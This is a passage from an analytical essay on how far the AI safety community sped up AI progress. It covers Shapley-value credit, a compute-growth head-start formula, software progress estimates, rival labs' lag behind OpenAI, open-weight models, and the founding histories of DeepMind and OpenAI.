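Sempere answered that this leaves Alice open to manipulation. If she always adapts to other people's commitments, Bob can commit early to a pet cause and get her to fund it too. David Manheim, who wrote *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, added that a large funder never really moves last, because other funders watch what it does and adjust. Both replies assume that Bob responds to Alice's behaviour. A donor thinking about AI today mostly faces spending that won't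 respond to their grants, since no technology company will cancel a data centre because a research institute received a grant. Ord's approach therefore seems right for that donor. Two safety funders looking at the same list of projects are more like Alice and Bob, because each can respond to what the other funds.

Shapley values do handle Parfit's case in which one of the four essential rescuers could save fifty other people alone, because the calculation includes those fifty. By staying, that rescuer adds 50 lives when joining first, second or third and 100 when joining last, an average of 62.5. Leaving is worth 50, so the rescuer stays.

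This success is less significant than it seems, because the rescuer could have compared the totals directly. The rescuer's choice changes only what all four achieve together. It changes that total by fifty lives, which changes the rescuer's own Shapley value by a quarter as much, or 12.5. In any case like this one, the choice with the higher total also has the higher Shapley value.

MichaelStJules, a commenter under Manheim's post, made a similar argument. Everyone's Shapley values add up to the total, so people who want to maximize the total don't need to work out the shares. Someone who maximizes only their own share may do redundant work to get credit. Manheim had called the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperation, although he said in a footnote that the answer depends on choices such as whether to credit groups or individuals. He now agreed that it was "the wrong tool". He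 also complained, with some justification, that telling people to model counterfactuals better is just telling them to get the right answer.

Another commenter, tobycrisford, showed how redundant work could arise. In Manheim's case of three teams with even odds, suppose success is worth 8 units and each team's attempt uses resources worth 2. The expected net gain is 2 units with one team or two, but only 1 with three. Each team's Shapley share of the three-team gain is still positive, at a third of a unit, so all three go ahead. Vasco Grilo, who had corrected an earlier version of this calculation, replied that a positive share only means that acting is better than doing nothing, and that the teams should also compare it with their other options.

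A third commenter, jh, objected that Shapley values are well defined only when everyone agrees on the value they are creating. Shapley similarly assumed that the players measure utility on the same scale. This need for agreement is a serious obstacle to dividing the good or harm that AI has done, because a chipmaker and a safety charity may disagree about whether faster AI is good. It is less of an obstacle to dividing months of acceleration, which both can count the same way.

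A donor can learn very little about the effect of the next grant from a share of past acceleration. In the example with months, most of the safety researchers' share comes from the possibility that capital could have reached them first. By the time a donor considers funding one more safety researcher, capital has already reached everybody. That researcher might speed AI up by a week or slow it down, and either would be consistent with a past share of five months.

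Even for praise and blame, the shares can look unfair, because they don't depend on effort. In *Shapley Values II*, Peter hears of a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work, and he phones Anna, who supplies all the money and does all the work. Both were essential, so Peter gets half the credit, the same as if he had paid half the money and done half the work. By the same rule, someone who introduced a lab's founder to its first investor, when nobody else would have, gets as large a share as the investor.

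## How does extra money, work or insight bring AI forward in time?

Actors contribute money, hours or ideas, but acceleration is a matter of weeks, months or years. A simple formula converts one into the other. Suppose some level of AI requires a fixed quantity of an input, such as computing power for training, and the input grows exponentially at a continuous rate g per year. Someone then makes a lasting contribution, so that at every later date there is a fraction e more of the input than there would have been. The input reaches the required quantity early by:

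Head start in years = ln(1 + e) / g

Without the contribution, the input would have taken exactly that long to grow by the fraction e. If the input multiplies by G every year, g is ln G.

If inputs grow 4.5-fold a year, g is about 1.5. A lasting 5 percent increase in inputs then brings AI forward by about 12 days, and a 2 percent increase brings it forward by about 5 days. The 4.5-fold rate is close to the 4.4-fold yearly growth that the research group Epoch AI found in the computing power used to train AI models since 2010.

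Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a faster rate of 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. At that rate, a 5 percent increase equals 11 days of growth, and a 2 percent increase equals about four and a half. The result changes little across Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year, with a 5 percent increase equal to between 10 and 13 days.

The figure measures the amount of calculation used to train a model. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5 times a year, because chips have improved. A donor should still use the rate for calculation, because 5 percent more money buys about 5 percent more calculation at current prices, and better chips would have supplied that extra calculation after 11 days anyway. Using the rate for costs would overstate the gain as 14 days.

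### Computing power and better algorithms

Better algorithms and data let a lab reach the same capability with less computation, which Epoch AI calls software progress. "Effective compute" is the amount of computation a lab uses multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If software halves the computation needed, a lab has twice as much effective compute on the same chips.

Nobody knows the rate of software progress precisely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collected estimates that range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their error margins. His own best guess, in February 2026, was 10× a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. Others give lower central figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3× to 4× a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025)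 gets 4× or 5×, depending on the model family used for calibration.

These rates and Epoch AI's figure for computing power give a rough division of recent progress. The two inputs multiply, so the shares below compare the logarithms of their growth rates.

| Software progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Share due to software | Head start from 5 percent more computing power |
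|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 0 | 11 days |
| 2 times | 10 times | 30% | 8 days |
| 3 times | 15 times | 41% | 7 days |
| 10 times | 50 times | 59% | 5 days |
| 50 times | 250 times | 71% | 3 days |

So software could account for anywhere from under a third to over two thirds of the growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate for a longer period, the past ten years, in which computing power grew by seven orders of magnitude and algorithms contributed a little over four, or somewhat more than a third of the total. The Shapley calculation that attributed 7 to 19 percent to algorithms covered only the improvement up to GPT-3.

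All these shares are harder to determine when an algorithm helps more as computing power grows. Ho describes an experiment from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that measured this effect by comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older kind of network called an LSTM. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as many operations. If computing power grows fivefold a year, the first saving is worth 14 months in the formula and the second is worth two years, so the same idea is worth more time to whoever has more chips.

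Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, nearly all of it from the transformer and from a later change in how labs balance a model's size against its training data. Ho is right to be wary of this number, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations. He also thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. If so, money bought some of the progress credited to insight.

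Still, a team at the University of Chicago found a similar pattern in the history of the field. A member of the team reported for Epoch AI that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the pattern as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic research won't work without limits on computing power. The pattern is also a reason to doubt that an early paper did much by itself. A method that helps only very large models has almost no effect until somebody can afford to train one, and by then other people may have thought of it.

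### What the formula leaves out

Most contributions don't produce the lasting increase that the formula requires. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a field that spends $200 million a year. The gift is 5 percent of one year's spending, but it produces a lasting 5 percent increase only if it attracts enough later money to keep the field 5 percent larger as it grows. If spending returns to its old path and progress each year depends only on the size of that year's largest training run, the head start lasts only until the end of the year.

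If progress depends on the total of all inputs so far, some of the head start from a one-year increase remains afterwards, but it shrinks quickly. When inputs grow fivefold each year, the latest year supplies 80 percent of the total. An extra 5 percent in that year is therefore 4 percent of the total at the end of that year, 0.8 percent a year later and 0.16 percent a year after that. The head start falls from 9 days to 2 days and then to 9 hours.

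Extra researchers are harder to convert into time gained than extra chips. Economists who study AI research describe its returns with a number r, where doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. A lasting 5 percent increase in cumulative effort then multiplies efficiency by 1.05^r. With effective compute growing 50-fold a year, this brings AI forward by about 5 days if r is 1 and half that if r is 0.5. According to Ho, published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Hiring 5 percent more people may also add less than 5 percent to useful effort, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. In a July 2026 report listed under Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing and recombining work could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

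Limited supplies of chips and power can also stop extra money from producing progress. Epoch AI says that the top labs have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole, but that within a few years they may hold too much of the supply to keep doing so. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If frontier training slowed to that rate, a 5 percent increase in computing power would bring progress forward by 19 days instead of 11, but the increase would also be harder to get. Almost all the computing power behind notable AI models depends on one chip foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the largest data centres take about two years to build. When supply is fixed, a lab with more money gets its chips by outbidding another buyer, and if that buyer is also a frontier lab, the frontier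 may not advance at all.

Labs have also scaled up by training for longer, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth since 2018. It expects longer training runs to stop being worthwhile at around nine months, a limit labs would reach in about 2027.

Finally, e has to be a fraction of the inputs that advance the frontier. A company that puts an existing model into customer-service software is spending money on AI, but it brings AGI closer only if its payments or its example lead to more frontier research. Suppose a fifth of all AI spending goes to frontier development. If an extra 1 percent of total spending all goes there, it raises frontier inputs by 5 percent and gives a head start of 11 days. If it is spread evenly, it raises them by 1 percent and gives a head start of 2 days. Converting a headline investment figure into weeks therefore requires an assumption about how much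 of the money goes to frontier development, and that assumption can affect the result more than the growth rate does.

### Does a head start shrink or grow?

An overhang is unused potential, such as spare chips or abilities that nobody has yet drawn out of existing models. According to the overhang argument, early progress uses up easy gains that people would otherwise have made later and more quickly, so a head start shrinks.

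Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, argued this way about language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he compared neglected opportunities to "dry tinder". If agents are weak only because few people have invested in them, investment will rise quickly once the incentives grow, and progress will be sudden. He therefore thought that "increased LM investment now will significantly slow down progress later". He similarly argued that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then change course more abruptly.

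The argument works best for ideas that other people were about to have. Suppose a safety researcher publishes a method that makes training 1.5 times as efficient, and someone else would have published it two years later. With computing power growing fivefold each year, AI reaches the capability levels due in those two years up to three months early. After that, everybody would have had the method anyway, so later levels arrive on their original dates unless the early progress also drew in money or people.

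Ngo rejects this reasoning in *What just happened?*. He thinks common sense weighs heavily against doing something you are worried about so that others will do less of it later. He also argues that people in the safety community used this reasoning to defend speeding up whichever input they were working on, each assuming that some other constraint would hold AI back. He calls this pattern the "bottleneck of the gaps". If one group speeds up algorithms because it thinks chips are the limit, and another speeds up chip production because it thinks algorithms are, there may be no constraint left to offset the speedup.

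Ngo's other objection is that progress compounds, because earlier work allows people to do more later. Christiano himself had argued that AI's contribution to its own improvement would increase gradually. Ngo adds that many safety researchers now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software very rapidly without needing many more chips. He doesn't expect one, but he says that anyone who does can't also count on a hardware shortage to slow progress later. That seems to me his most damaging objection, because it uses his opponents' own forecasts.

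Compounding does not automatically make a head start longer, though. Suppose AI's capability, on some scale, doubles every year, and a contribution puts it one month ahead. Capability is then 6 percent higher at every later date than it would have been. The absolute gap widens each year, but each milestone still comes one month early. The same is true if progress speeds up as AI improves, provided its pace depends only on how good AI already is, because the same history then happens a month sooner.

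The head start grows in months only if the contribution raises the pace of research. A tool that permanently made all AI research 1 percent faster would bring forward a milestone one year away by 4 days, and one ten years away by 36 days. A head start shrinks when progress also depends on inputs that won't arrive any sooner. For example, a better algorithm may have to wait for a data centre that was going to open in 2028 anyway. So the dispute depends partly on how much of the research AI now does itself, and on whether anything else is holding the research back.

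According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's codebase before February 2025 and more than 80 percent by May 2026. By then a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

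Thomas Kwa of the evaluation group METR has argued that producing more code doesn't necessarily speed up research proportionately. If half of a researcher's time goes on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding can at most double the pace of research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure research as well as code. The company found that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude judge how automated they were. The trend is more informative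 than the 26 percent, because Claude was grading its own work and the share of tasks it led doesn't measure how much it contributed to progress.

The best outside evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

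METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That supports Ngo's side for work done now, because a head start shrinks less when research has fewer bottlenecks. Ho had leaned the other way in February. He expected a shortage of computing power to limit automated research, but still gave about a 15 percent chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

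These measurements matter less than they might seem to for contributions made in 2018. AI was doing almost none of the research then, so any compounding in the early years had to come through investors, recruits and other researchers' ideas. Any head start that remained in 2025 would have brought the automation of research forward by about the same amount, but none would have remained if other people had already caught up.

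## Would deep learning have advanced as fast without the safety community?

Chipmakers, universities and technology companies had their own reasons to improve AI, so defenders of the safety community often say that AI would have advanced almost as fast without this small group. This argument is strong for most of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. It is weaker for the decision, between about 2018 and 2020, to build far larger language models than any before.

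### Chips, companies and the transformer

Nvidia designed its graphics chips for video games, and in 2007 it released software that let programmers use them for other calculations. By 2009 a group at Stanford was training neural networks on the chips, and in 2011 a Swiss group used them to win image recognition contests. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. They trained their network on two gaming cards in less than a week. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

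Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind then bid for the three researchers' new company, and Google won. Facebook opened an AI lab in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who dismisses fears that AI will cause human extinction. The big technology companies could already make money from better search, speech recognition and advertising. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, which they designed to improve machine translation.

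None of this required anyone to worry about AGI. The main exception in this period is DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg did worry about it, but neither the ImageNet result nor the transformer came from DeepMind.

### Simultaneous invention

Historical research also supports the defence. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once a culture has the ingredients, somebody will combine them, so a society with boats and steam engines will get steamboats. In 1961 Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further. He thought that many discoveries with a single known discoverer had been pursued by other people too, who gave up when one person published.

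But even an inevitable invention can arrive late. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries and found that the discoverers were within a year of each other in about a fifth of them, but ten or more years apart in about a third. A ten-year delay would matter a great deal in an argument about the pace of AI.

In AI, too, different groups have made the same discovery. In December 2017, researchers at Baidu reported that the errors of neural networks fall predictably as the training data grows. OpenAI published its better-known paper on such "scaling laws" in January 2020. But Baidu did not follow up its finding with a giant language model, so willingness to invest heavily in the idea seems to have been rarer than the idea itself.

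Ideas that somebody discovered and kept quiet are better evidence, because they show what happens when one discoverer doesn't spread the idea. According to *What just happened?*, an independent researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to work through a problem in steps) more than a year before it became mainstream. Ngo understands that she didn't publicise it widely because she feared speeding AI up. Google researchers published the method in January 2022, less than two years after GPT-3 became available to try it on.

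A commenter under Ngo's post tells a similar story about ACS, a small research group. In early 2023 its members discussed letting language models think in writing and giving them software to help them act as agents. They thought these were easy ways to make AI more capable, so they didn't write the ideas up. Within about two years, several companies were selling both.

Judging by known rediscoveries, withholding a good idea seems to delay it by a year or two at most. But this sample is biased, because it excludes any idea that a safety researcher kept quiet about and nobody else ever found.

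### Who else would have built GPT-3?

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and GPT-3 in May 2020, with 175 billion. Other firms were also scaling up between the two, though in smaller steps. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, Google trained T5 with 11 billion, and Microsoft trained one with 17 billion.

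Some of these projects had ties to OpenAI. Nvidia's model copied GPT-2's design, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. T5 is the best candidate for independent work, but it followed Google's earlier model BERT, which had improved on OpenAI's first GPT.

T5 still allows a rough estimate of when a model like GPT-3 would have appeared without OpenAI. OpenAI estimated that T5 took about a tenth as much computation to train as GPT-3. If Google had increased its computation fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for frontier language models since 2020, it would have closed that gap in 17 months, by March 2021, ten months after GPT-3. But the fivefold rate comes from a period when everybody was reacting to GPT-3. If growth had been half as fast on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.2 times a year, Google would have closed the gap in August 2022, more than two years after GPT-3.

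The models that other groups really did build at this scale came out between eleven months and two years after GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 billion | 11 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion | 12 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 15 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 17 |
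| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 19 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 23 |
| OPT | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | 24 |

Parameter counts flatter some of the followers. Huawei, for instance, trained its model on much less text than OpenAI had used.

Most of these were also responses to GPT-3. Huawei and Naver were building Chinese and Korean counterparts, and Meta said it wanted to match GPT-3's size and performance. PaLM has the strongest case for being developed independently, since Google had been building language models all along, but its developers had nearly two years to learn from GPT-3. So the dates mostly measure how long it took to copy a published result, not when someone else would have tried it without GPT-3's example.

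DeepMind, which built Gopher, paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2, according to Ngo, who worked there at the time. This is surprising because DeepMind had Google's money and an explicit interest in AGI, which made it the obvious candidate to replace OpenAI. Its senior scientists had strong views about which insights would lead to AGI, and they saw the GPT models as feats of engineering. The few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed it would need some kind of body. One team worked for a while on a huge virtual world called Gaia, where agents were supposed to learn intelligence by hunting and eating each other.

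This changed when Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI. Ngo quotes the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who writes in *The Infinity Machine* that Irving "tipped the balance". Irving knew, but couldn't tell his new colleagues, that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher. Gopher therefore began too early to be simply a reaction to GPT-3's success, but it wasn't independent of OpenAI.

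Most of OpenAI's rivals had the money to train a model like GPT-3 but were not convinced that a much larger language model would be worth having. Outside estimates put the computation for GPT-3's final training run at around $5 million, in a year when Google's parent company spent more than $27 billion on research and development. Around 2018 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote a long, unpublished document arguing that progress came mainly from "a big blob of compute". In 2019 Jan Leike drew on similar intuitions in a talk to DeepMind's safety team, arguing that AGI was about six years away. Ngo recalls that almost nobody else at DeepMind except Legg was sympathetic.

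People worried about AGI were a small part of the field, but they made up a large part of the few who expected it soon. That makes them harder to replace in the bet on scale than in anything else they did. (Ngo notes that Amodei and Leike also expected AGI to have arrived by now, so they were right mainly about the direction.)

DeepMind's indifference is still weaker evidence than it looks. Google researchers outside DeepMind built BERT and T5, and in 2017 some of them trained a network with 137 billion parameters, using a design that activates only a small part of the network at once. Without OpenAI, these researchers might have needed time to persuade Google's management to make language models bigger, but they had already thought of doing it.

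### How far behind are the followers now?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a current measure of how quickly other groups catch up. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key releases from 2026, all from Chinese companies, which have few ties to the safety community.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when it came out in November 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because another 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

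Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability, up from three months in its previous measurement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI testing institute put it at four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These figures are more reliable as snapshots than as evidence of a trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period in which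 it was made.

Meta may be a better stand-in for a frontier lab without the safety community, since its resources are similar to those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic but its ties to the community are much weaker. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had passed that score 62 days earlier, although the margins of error are wider than the differences between the scores.

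Followers trail the leading labs by two to six months, but without the leaders the world would probably have waited longer than that for the same advances, because followers learn from leaders. They know which approaches work, so they don't waste money on the ones that fail. They can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train their own models on its outputs. Investors also fund them because the leader succeeded. By Raschka's measure, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. OpenAI had already shown with its o1 model that training a model to reason at length before answering was worthwhile, so DeepSeek only had to work out how to do it.

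Suppose a leader and a follower start level, and in three years the leader makes progress that would have taken the follower six years alone. By copying, the follower keeps the measured lag to four months, but without the leader, AI would have reached the same point three years later. If the follower could have matched the leader's pace alone, removing the leader would have hardly delayed AI, and the measured lag could still be four months.

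The lag can also overstate how much the leader sped up progress. A company that can rent or copy a rival's model has less reason to do original research, and might do more of it if the rival disappeared. Chinese developers also have trouble buying the best chips, so they may be slower replacements than a well-supplied American company. Still, learning from the leader probably has the larger effect, especially for methods that nobody had tried before.

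So the 2026 figures are good evidence that if one leading lab stopped today, others would soon reach its current level, but poor evidence about 2019, when OpenAI had fewer followers and there was much less to copy.

### Hao's claim and falling costs

The journalist Karen Hao rejects the idea that OpenAI's path was inevitable. In a passage from her book *Empire of AI* that Ngo quotes, she attributes that path to OpenAI's billionaire origins, its unusual ideology, and Sam Altman's drive, network and talent for raising money. She concludes that the huge cost of OpenAI's models, and the race it set off, "could only ever have arisen from the one place it actually did".

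Ngo disagrees that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, and thinks people who make this claim underestimate Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to pack in more computing power, which makes calculation cheaper. If training a model costs less every year, more companies can afford to try it, and eventually one of them will.

Falling chip prices are a good answer to the claim that nobody else could have built a large language model, but on their own they take effect slowly. Epoch AI's growth rates for computation and cost imply that the same money buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year. If Google had kept spending only what it spent to train T5 in 2019, it would have reached GPT-3's amount of computation in early 2026. If better algorithms had also cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, Google could have matched GPT-3's performance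 by about May 2021. But many of those algorithms came from people who were working on large language models because GPT-3 had impressed them. Chip prices also depend partly on the AI boom, which gave Nvidia and its suppliers far more money to invest in better chips.

Hao was also writing about something narrower than Ngo was, namely the cost of the models and the race to scale them. Cheap chips don't explain why companies decided to spend so much so quickly. "Only ever" is still too strong, because Google, Meta and several Chinese companies had the means to start a race, and competition over search or advertising could have given one of them a motive. A race would probably have begun without OpenAI, though perhaps some years later.

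### When the replacement is another safety researcher

Ngo expects that the team behind ChatGPT justified its launch by saying that someone else would do it otherwise. His most damaging argument is that the main candidates who might have launched it instead were also researchers who said they cared about alignment, and that they were making the same excuse. He calls this, at the very least, a "colossal coordination failure".

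His history of scaling fits this. Amodei led the push for larger models at OpenAI and later ran Anthropic, while Irving got DeepMind to take them seriously. If Irving had stayed at OpenAI, DeepMind would still have seen GPT-3 in May 2020 and could have started then, so he may have moved its start forward by only a few months. If Amodei had left the field, a colleague might have argued for the same training runs. Each can plausibly argue that he was replaceable, but that argument doesn't work for the safety community as a whole, because its effect depends on when someone outside it would first have pushed for larger models.

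Ngo overstates this for chatbots. Google had announced its chatbot LaMDA in 2021. Meta released a chatbot in August 2022, and Character.AI, founded by two former Google engineers who had worked on LaMDA, opened its own to the public that September, both before ChatGPT came out in November. An outsider might well have produced a hit chatbot within a year or so. But all three chatbots came after GPT-3, so they are weaker evidence about what would have happened without the earlier bet on scale.

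The excuse is also flawed for individuals, because it treats everyone else's choices as fixed. The researchers knew each other, worked together and read the same arguments, so one who refused and explained why might have changed some of the others' minds. Ngo recommends that people act as though they are choosing for a much wider group, partly because others will copy them and partly because others are reasoning in the same way. He planned to write another post about the "someone else will do it" mindset, which he thinks skews many decisions in the field.

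The same dispute continues over what the labs should do now. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against the view that safety-minded companies must stop on their own even if they expect the race to continue without them. If a global pause is impossible, he wants the leading companies that take alignment seriously to pause together and use their lead for safety research until others are about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is in practice the same as that of people who only want to win, because in both the good side builds dangerous AI first.

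Alexander correctly measures the safety-minded companies' lead as a group, by counting the time between them and the first company that doesn't share their concern. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all paused in April 2026 and Meta had not, Epoch AI's scores suggest they would have had a lead of about two months. The pause might have lasted longer than two months, because Meta would have had nobody ahead of it to learn from.

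## What part did safety advocates play in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic?

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was probably needling a man who wanted both labs to stop, but much of what he said can be checked against interviews, emails and court records.

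### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

Shane Legg was afraid of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Wood's *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (2009) reports that Legg spoke to about fifty people at a London college on Halloween 2009 and ended with a slide about the early 2020s that he called "the Halloween Scenario". In 2011 he gave an interview to Less Wrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, and NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* calls him very candid there about the risks. Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century, and said that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI was maybe 5 percent, maybe 50.

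Legg still wanted AGI development to go ahead. In 2009 he had criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, for betting on a single, provably safe design. He thought this would almost certainly fail, and that the institute should act more like a venture capital firm, backing several promising AGI teams and dropping those that made no progress.

Demis Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, and had worked on video games and then neuroscience. Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" (quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*). Hassabis and Legg met as researchers at University College London, and the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's brother. So the safety community didn't bring the founders together, though it helped them find money.

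The Singularity Institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky had started in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis spoke about building AGI in San Francisco in August 2010, according to Journal of Petroleum Technology's *DeepMind and Google*. Accounts of what happened next differ a little:

- Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. In their version Hassabis saw a chessboard at a cocktail party in Thiel's house and knew that he had his opening. He had been preparing for the meeting for a year.
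- Mallaby told the audience at Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and talked about bishops and knights. Thiel invited him home the next day, and there he made his pitch. Mallaby didn't mention Yudkowsky.
- The blog Millicosm's *Book Review* of the same biography has Legg introducing Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introducing the pair to Thiel.

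The disagreement is mostly about which room the chess conversation took place in. Nobody denies that Yudkowsky made the introduction.

DeepMind would probably have reached Thiel, its first investor, without him. Hassabis had planned his approach for a year and was speaking at a conference that Thiel had helped to found. Finding an investor without the conference would have been harder. Hassabis recalled in 2026 that investors were "quite confused" by his plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else (McDowell 2026). Mallaby says that "there was no plan B", since nobody else was crazy enough to invest. Thiel got half of the company for about $2 million, terms that founders with a second offer are unlikely to have accepted.

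This shortage of investors didn't last. At the end of 2012 Google bid $44 million to win the auction for Geoffrey Hinton and his two students, who had no product either. By then Thiel had lost interest in investing more in DeepMind, partly because he thought AI had become too mainstream. If Hassabis and Legg had failed in 2010 and tried again after the auction, DeepMind might have started about two and a half years late. They might well have given up on a company instead and taken jobs at Google, which had its own deep learning team from 2011.

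Thiel's fund also backed Vicarious, an AGI start-up that had its own speaker at the Summit. Vicarious never became a frontier lab, and Google's parent company bought it in 2022. So the Summit and Thiel's money may have been necessary for DeepMind in 2010, but they were far from enough to make a start-up a frontier lab.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Elon Musk seems to have got his fear of AI from Hassabis. In about 2012 the two had lunch at SpaceX, and Musk explained that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis said that would work unless superintelligent machines followed the colonists there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. He boasted about his stake to Larry Page, Google's chief executive, which may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind. Musk also tried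 to buy it, but Mallaby says Hassabis refused because Musk didn't have the computers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Musk recommended it on Twitter within weeks, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised the book in a February 2015 blog post and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thanked Dario Amodei, Luke Muehlhauser (then head of MIRI) and Holden Karnofsky (later head of the funder now called Coefficient Giving) for comments on drafts. Three months later, Altman sent Musk the email proposing that someone other than Google should build AI first.

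Musk began worrying about AI roughly two years before *Superintelligence* was published, so the book can't have started his worry. It did offer a reason to care who built superintelligence first, because Bostrom argued that the first project to do so might gain lasting control over everybody else. Bostrom concluded that races were dangerous and that developers should collaborate. Musk and Altman accepted his premise but founded a competing lab, OpenAI.

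Emails released in the lawsuit *Musk v. OpenAI* support the view that OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind in particular. In June 2015 Altman proposed a lab to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to everything. The following February Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, and also worried about giving Musk that power.

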